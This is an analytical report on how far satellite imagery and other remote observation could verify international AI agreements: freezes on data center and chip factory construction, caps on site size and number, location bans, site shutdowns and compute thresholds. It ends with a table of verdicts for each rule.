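Khazna's premature claim about the steelwork at Ajman was one of several optimistic statements. In October 2024 the company said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said the first phase would be finished in December 2026, which FAS considers much more realistic. An image from November 2025 shows builders still working on the roof. Khazna's announcement that it had broken ground was accurate, though. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement, 14 October 2024, shows disturbed earth inside a newly marked perimeter.

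SynMax makes this kind of comparison across the United States. It records when crews clear the land and when the first structure goes up, then predicts an opening date from how long earlier projects took. It uses no interviews, permits or inside information, according to SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*. In April 2026 the *Financial Times* used SynMax's data to report that about 40% of US data center projects due that year were at risk of running more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The research firm IIR Energy checked the findings against permits, according to InfoCom's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα έργα data center απειλούν την ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026).

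One of the delayed projects is a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Vantage is building for OpenAI. Vantage had promised the first building for the second half of 2026. In early April, only one of the six planned buildings showed signs of construction, according to Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment*. OpenAI replied that its construction was "proceeding as planned".

SynMax also published its dates for four other projects, as they stood on 23 April 2026:

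| Project | Land clearing | First structure | Announced opening | SynMax's median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC01 | 3 September 2025 | 3 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 20 April 2027 |
| CMH-02-1 | 12 July 2025 | 13 November 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| CMH-02-2 | 21 February 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 31 December 2027 | 11 May 2027 |
| CLT04 | 13 March 2026 | None yet | 30 June 2026 | 12 December 2027 |

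For each of the three projects with a first structure, SynMax estimates an opening date exactly 413 days after that structure appeared. SynMax therefore seems to add a typical build time to an observed date, without judging how fast each crew is working. The observed dates are good evidence, but the forecasts are averages, and a state that rushed construction could open a site sooner. SynMax gives no error rate for the forecasts.

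The closest thing to a test of a construction freeze happened in Amarillo, Texas, where work on one of the largest planned data centers stalled. Fermi America raised $746 million in October 2025 and expected to open its first million square feet by April 2026. Crews began clearing land in October 2025, but satellite images in Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) show that the site looked essentially the same in April 2026 as it had in February, with no buildings started. Meanwhile, Fermi stated on its website that the initial phase of construction was already complete. Cleanview estimated that even if Fermi had signed a main tenant in April, the first buildings would not have opened until May 2027, according to Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026).

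Images can confirm that nobody is building at a known address, which lets an analyst expose a company's exaggerated claims of progress. These companies all had reason to exaggerate, but a state breaking a freeze would try to hide its project, and an analyst would have to search the whole country to find it.

The gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site are closer to a real violation. Aerial photographs showed 35 of them, and the permit was for 15. The check was simple because the permit specified a number of large outdoor machines, which anyone could count in a sharp photograph. FAS thinks a satellite image would have worked as well, which matters because a rival government can't fly an airplane over another country's data centers. But the photographers already knew which site to look at, and a count of turbines doesn't show how many were running.

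### How much warning construction gives

Build times vary a great deal, partly because companies and analysts measure them between different points.

| Project | Measured from | Measured to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, in an existing factory | Start of work | Installation complete | 122 days |
| Colossus 2 | Start of construction | 1 gigawatt, as xAI projected | 12 months |
| Stargate, Abilene | Start of construction | First 200 megawatts | 15 months |
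| Huawei, Horinger, Building 1 | Land clearing | Operation | 20 months |
| Four US projects tracked by SynMax | Land clearing | Estimated opening | 15 to 21 months |
| Large US sites tracked by Epoch AI in 2025 | Start of construction | 1 gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years |

The last row comes from Epoch AI and is the best general guide for gigawatt sites. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months as typical for data centers in general.

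The first phase at Abilene is about the size needed for the reference run. A state that built at the same pace would open its halls after 15 months and finish the run almost five months later, about 20 months after breaking ground.

Other governments could notice construction early. In June 2026, Industrial Info Resources and SynMax announced a service that combines facility records with weekly observations of more than 680 data center locations. Photographing that many places every week would cost about $35 million a year at $1,000 per sharp image. If analysts noticed the land clearing within a month, their government would have about 19 months to respond.

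However, a cleared field is weak evidence of a data center. Suppose the analysts wait until cooling equipment appears, three months before the halls open. They would then have about eight months before the run ends. If their government needs two months to confirm the finding and two more to agree on a response, about four months would remain for the response to work.

Converting a factory leaves less time. At xAI's speed, the conversion and the reference run together take 267 days, about nine months. A government that photographed every large factory once a quarter might not notice the conversion for the first three months, which would leave six. If the new site were as large as Colossus 2, the run would take only ten days, so nearly all of the warning would have to come during construction.

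Remote observation gives no warning that an existing data hall is about to be used for training. The owner can load different software and start training the same day without changing how the building looks.

### What a freeze would leave in place

The 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running in the world's data centers at the end of 2025 could complete 300 to 400 reference runs a year if they did nothing else. If the stock triples in 2026, as Epoch expects, a freeze signed at the end of that year would leave enough for 900 to 1,200 runs a year. Colossus 2 alone could complete about 37 a year.

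A freeze on construction therefore doesn't limit runs of this size, but it slows the growth of the largest runs. The largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which means it grows about 3.3-fold a year. Under a freeze, owners could still replace old chips with better ones, which Scher and Thiergart estimate would multiply capacity by about 1.6 a year. At these rates, the largest site would have about 4 times its present capacity after three years, instead of 35 times.

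Better algorithms would offset part of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the effective size of the largest possible run would grow about 4.8-fold a year under a freeze and 9.8-fold without one. A capability that would take two years to reach without a freeze would take almost three with one.

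This rough calculation assumes that Epoch's trend would have continued, though shortages of money or electricity might have ended it. It also assumes that algorithms would improve as fast under a freeze, though researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. And it ignores the possibility that developers could link several existing sites to train one model, which would weaken the freeze. Still, a delay of about a year seems a fair guess for a freeze lasting a few years, and some governments might find that worth having.

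Another gap is that a state could sign the freeze with several empty buildings already standing and fill them with chips afterwards. At Horinger, for example, Huawei had nearly finished Building 4 more than a year before Epoch counted it as operational.

### Caps on size and number

A cap on size is harder to verify than a freeze because the observer has to estimate a number. Suppose no site may have more than 500 megawatts of IT power. Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so verifiers might decide to challenge only sites that they estimate at above 700 megawatts. If an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it, they would wrongly challenge about 10% of the sites exactly at the cap. They would miss about 72% of sites with 600 megawatts, a fifth over the cap, but only about 9% of sites with 1,000 megawatts, twice the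 cap.

The bigger weakness is that the cap limits only power, while the computation a site can do also depends on its chips. With chips like those at Horinger, a 500-megawatt site has about 240,000 H100-equivalents and finishes the reference run in two months. With the chips Epoch projects for Omaha's fifth building, it has 2.5 million and finishes in six days. To stop any single site from completing the run within a year, negotiators would have to set the cap at about 83 megawatts if owners had only chips like Horinger's. If owners could buy the chips projected for Omaha, the cap would have to be about 8 megawatts, and a data center that small is hard to recognize from above.

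A cap on the number of large sites is easier to check, since analysts only have to count the sites, without measuring each one precisely. But the treaty would have to define a site. Otherwise, an owner limited to ten large sites could build a campus in two halves on either side of a road, connect them by cable and call them two small sites.

### Bans on building in given places

A ban on building in a particular area makes the search much smaller. Photographing an area the size of Maine, about 92,000 square kilometers, costs about $1.4 million at the lowest commercial price, while photographing all of China costs about a hundred times as much. If the area has 1,000 large industrial buildings, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them produces ten false alarms, compared with about 2,000 in the nationwide search described earlier.

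States have accepted rules of this kind. The 1991 START treaty, for example, forbade basing long-range missiles at space-launch sites, where they would have been easy to confuse with space rockets. A hidden data center's heat would be hardest to find on the grounds of large power plants, in mines and on the coast, so an AI agreement could similarly ban data centers from those places.

Remote observation alone can support a ban on data centers in a particular place only if the ban applies to every builder. President Trump said he would not allow US companies to build data centers abroad, a restriction that depends on the builder as well as the location. An analyst can see a new data center in Malaysia in satellite images but cannot tell from them whether an American company will own or rent it.

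A local ban also restrains AI development very little, because the owner can build somewhere else. According to InfoCom, more than eleven US states were considering temporary pauses on data center construction in April 2026. Satellites could easily check those pauses, but developers would still have most of the country if all of them took effect. Local bans are more useful for protecting other rules than for limiting AI development directly.

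### Shutting down named sites

The parties could also agree to switch off particular data centers. The locations of these sites would already be known, but confirming that one is idle takes many images, and a large site could complete the reference run with a small share of its chips.

Detection time depends on how often a running site shows a visible sign. Going by Bernstein's experience at Portsmouth, three satellite passes a week yield about one usable image every nine days. If a cheating owner's site shows vapor or moving fans in 30% of those images, analysts need seven images, or about nine weeks, for a 90% chance of catching it. If the owner is careful and the signs appear in only 10%, analysts need 22 images, which take 28 weeks to collect, longer than the run.

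Negotiators could make a restriction easier to verify by requiring a change that shows in every photograph, such as removing the cooling towers or chillers and leaving the bare concrete uncovered. North Korea did something like this in 2008, when it blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor in front of foreign journalists. It restarted the reactor in 2013, using a river for cooling, so the demolition delayed the program but did not end it.

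Removing the cooling equipment doesn't disable the chips either, since the owner could move the chips to another building. Under the draft agreement mentioned above, if inspectors can't verify how chips are being used, the owner must power them off, and on-site inspectors or another approved mechanism must keep confirming that they are off.

### Freezing chip factories

Advanced chip factories are in some ways easier to monitor by satellite than data centers, because they are enormous, there are few of them, and they take years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A government that saw a banned factory under construction would have years to respond.

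The existing factories are also easy to list. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips (the main processors), according to the draft agreement, and probably only two or three of its plants support the process used to make most AI chips.

Outside observers would struggle to tell an advanced chip factory from an ordinary one. Wasil and colleagues list semiconductor plants among the things that satellites could detect, but the signs they describe belong to data centers. Factories for car chips and AI chips both need clean rooms, cooling, backup power and a substation, and they differ in the machines inside. The draft agreement counts a chip as advanced if its maker uses a process of 28 nanometers or finer, which nobody can determine from satellite images of the building. Observers could check a freeze on all large new chip factories, but that would also stop factories that make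 chips for cars and washing machines, which would make it much harder to win support for the rule.

Like the data center freeze, it would take effect slowly. Chipmakers sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If a freeze held sales at that level, the world's stock would reach about 60 million at the end of 2028 instead of the end of 2026. The real delay would be shorter because factories already under construction would open, new designs would get more computing out of each wafer, and existing plants could switch production lines from phone chips to AI chips. The draft agreement would have monitors follow AI chips from the start of fabrication, which requires people inside the plants, and would halt production wherever that proved impossible.

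### Rules about the computation itself

Most proposals start with a threshold on training compute, which remote observation can do little to check. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed that limit in seven hours, overnight between two satellite passes, and return to serving customers in the morning. A site with 1,000 would need 29 days, but it draws only one or two megawatts and may be impossible to find.

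Satellites could help verify a much higher threshold, such as 10²⁸ operations. A training run of that size takes about 800,000 H100-equivalents working for a year, and among the sites discussed so far, only Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 could do that alone. Inspectors could therefore use images to make a short list of sites to visit. Images couldn't clear any of those sites, because a data center running lawful inference could look the same as one running a prohibited training run. The list would also miss a run split among several sites.

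A ban on training that permits inference is harder to verify remotely. Both activities need the same halls, chips and power, so an observer can't tell from a site's size which one it is running. The pattern of power draw over time could help a verifier with a meter on the site's supply, but a satellite can't record it.

Remote sensing cannot observe whether a developer has met a duty to test its models. Baker and colleagues explain that checking almost any rule on models means identifying which model, data and code the developer actually used. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a protected part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved, which would show that the tested model is the deployed one. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

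### Small clusters in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to halt progress toward AI much more capable than humans. It shows what a government would need to limit small clusters as well as large sites.

The MIRI draft would require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be moved into a declared facility within 120 days. Each country would submit a register of its chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would fit in an office closet and draw 19 to 34 kilowatts under the reference run's assumptions.

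MIRI chose a threshold of 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, even on optimistic assumptions. It doesn't expect anyone to find such clusters from orbit. It estimates that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. It is unsure about those with 1,000, and thinks those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For clusters that can't be found from orbit, it relies on sales records, police powers, whistleblowers and monitoring of the chip supply chain.

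The limit is low because of the same threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 16 in eight years. Any rule that relies on the banned object being large enough to detect becomes less useful as the necessary size shrinks. MIRI's proposal would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, and would check compliance through interviews and informants because the ban concerns what a few thousand people are thinking about.

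MIRI also considers a staged register, in which sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents would be registered within ten days and those above 10,000 within the following 30. Satellites could help check these two stages, at least where owners haven't disguised their buildings, but would be of no use for the later stages.

### Images as a trigger for inspections

Most specialists see satellite images as a way to decide where inspectors should go. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses them to evaluate what states declare about their nuclear activities and to plan its visits. FAS recommends them as one element of verification for AI agreements, and finds them better suited to tracking construction than to watching a finished site operate. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors can often substitute for monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet.

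The MIRI draft would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. That is more than the three or seven that the superpowers argued over in 1963. If inspectors picked 20 sites at random from the 108 suspected sites left by the earlier nationwide search, they would have an 85% chance of finding at least one of the nine real ones.

The draft has a serious flaw, though, because each inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or presuming that it hides one, as is common in nuclear matters. A country would then risk more by vetoing an inspection, but governments have wrongly made this presumption before, as they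 did with Iraq.

The 24-hour delay also affects rules about computation more than rules about construction. An owner can't remove a cooling plant or a 100-megawatt building in a day, so an inspector sent to check a construction freeze will still find the evidence, but an owner can stop a training run and delete its files in minutes. Images and inspections work well together for rules about buildings. To check rules about computation, inspectors would also need chip records that the owner couldn't have altered.

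### Verdicts

The times below assume frequent images of known or suspected sites and an owner who hasn't hidden the building.

| Rule | What is observed | Time to detection | Main way it fails | Verdict from remote observation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on building very large data centers | Land clearing, steel frames, then cooling equipment | Weeks for the clearing; about a year to recognize a data center | Existing sites can already do hundreds of reference runs a year | Supportable; delays the largest runs |
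| Cap on the size of sites | Cooling capacity | Months, once the equipment is outdoors | Better chips do more computing within the same power | Supportable for large excesses in power only |
| Cap on the number of large sites | Count of large sites | As for the freeze | Owners split one site into several | Supportable if the treaty defines a site |
| Ban on building in given places | Any large new building in the area | Weeks to months | Owners build elsewhere | Supportable, but restrains little |
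| Shutdown of named sites | Vapor, moving fans, warm equipment | Nine weeks or more | Owners run a small share of the chips or move them | Partly supportable; better if owners must remove the cooling |
| Freeze on all large new chip factories | Construction over several years | Months, with years to spare | Existing factories switch to AI chips | Supportable, with a slow effect |
| Freeze on advanced chip factories only | The same construction | Months to see a factory; no way to see what it makes | Advanced and ordinary factories look alike | Not supportable without inspectors |
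| Threshold on training compute | Upper limit on what a site could have done | None for the run itself | A lawful site can cross the limit overnight | Not supportable; images can only shorten the list of suspects |
| Training ban that permits inference | Nothing that separates the two | None | Owners change the software | Not supportable |
| Limit on small clusters | Nothing | None | Clusters fit in ordinary rooms | Not supportable; needs chip registration |
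| Duty to test models | Nothing | None | The evidence is in files on a server | Not supportable |
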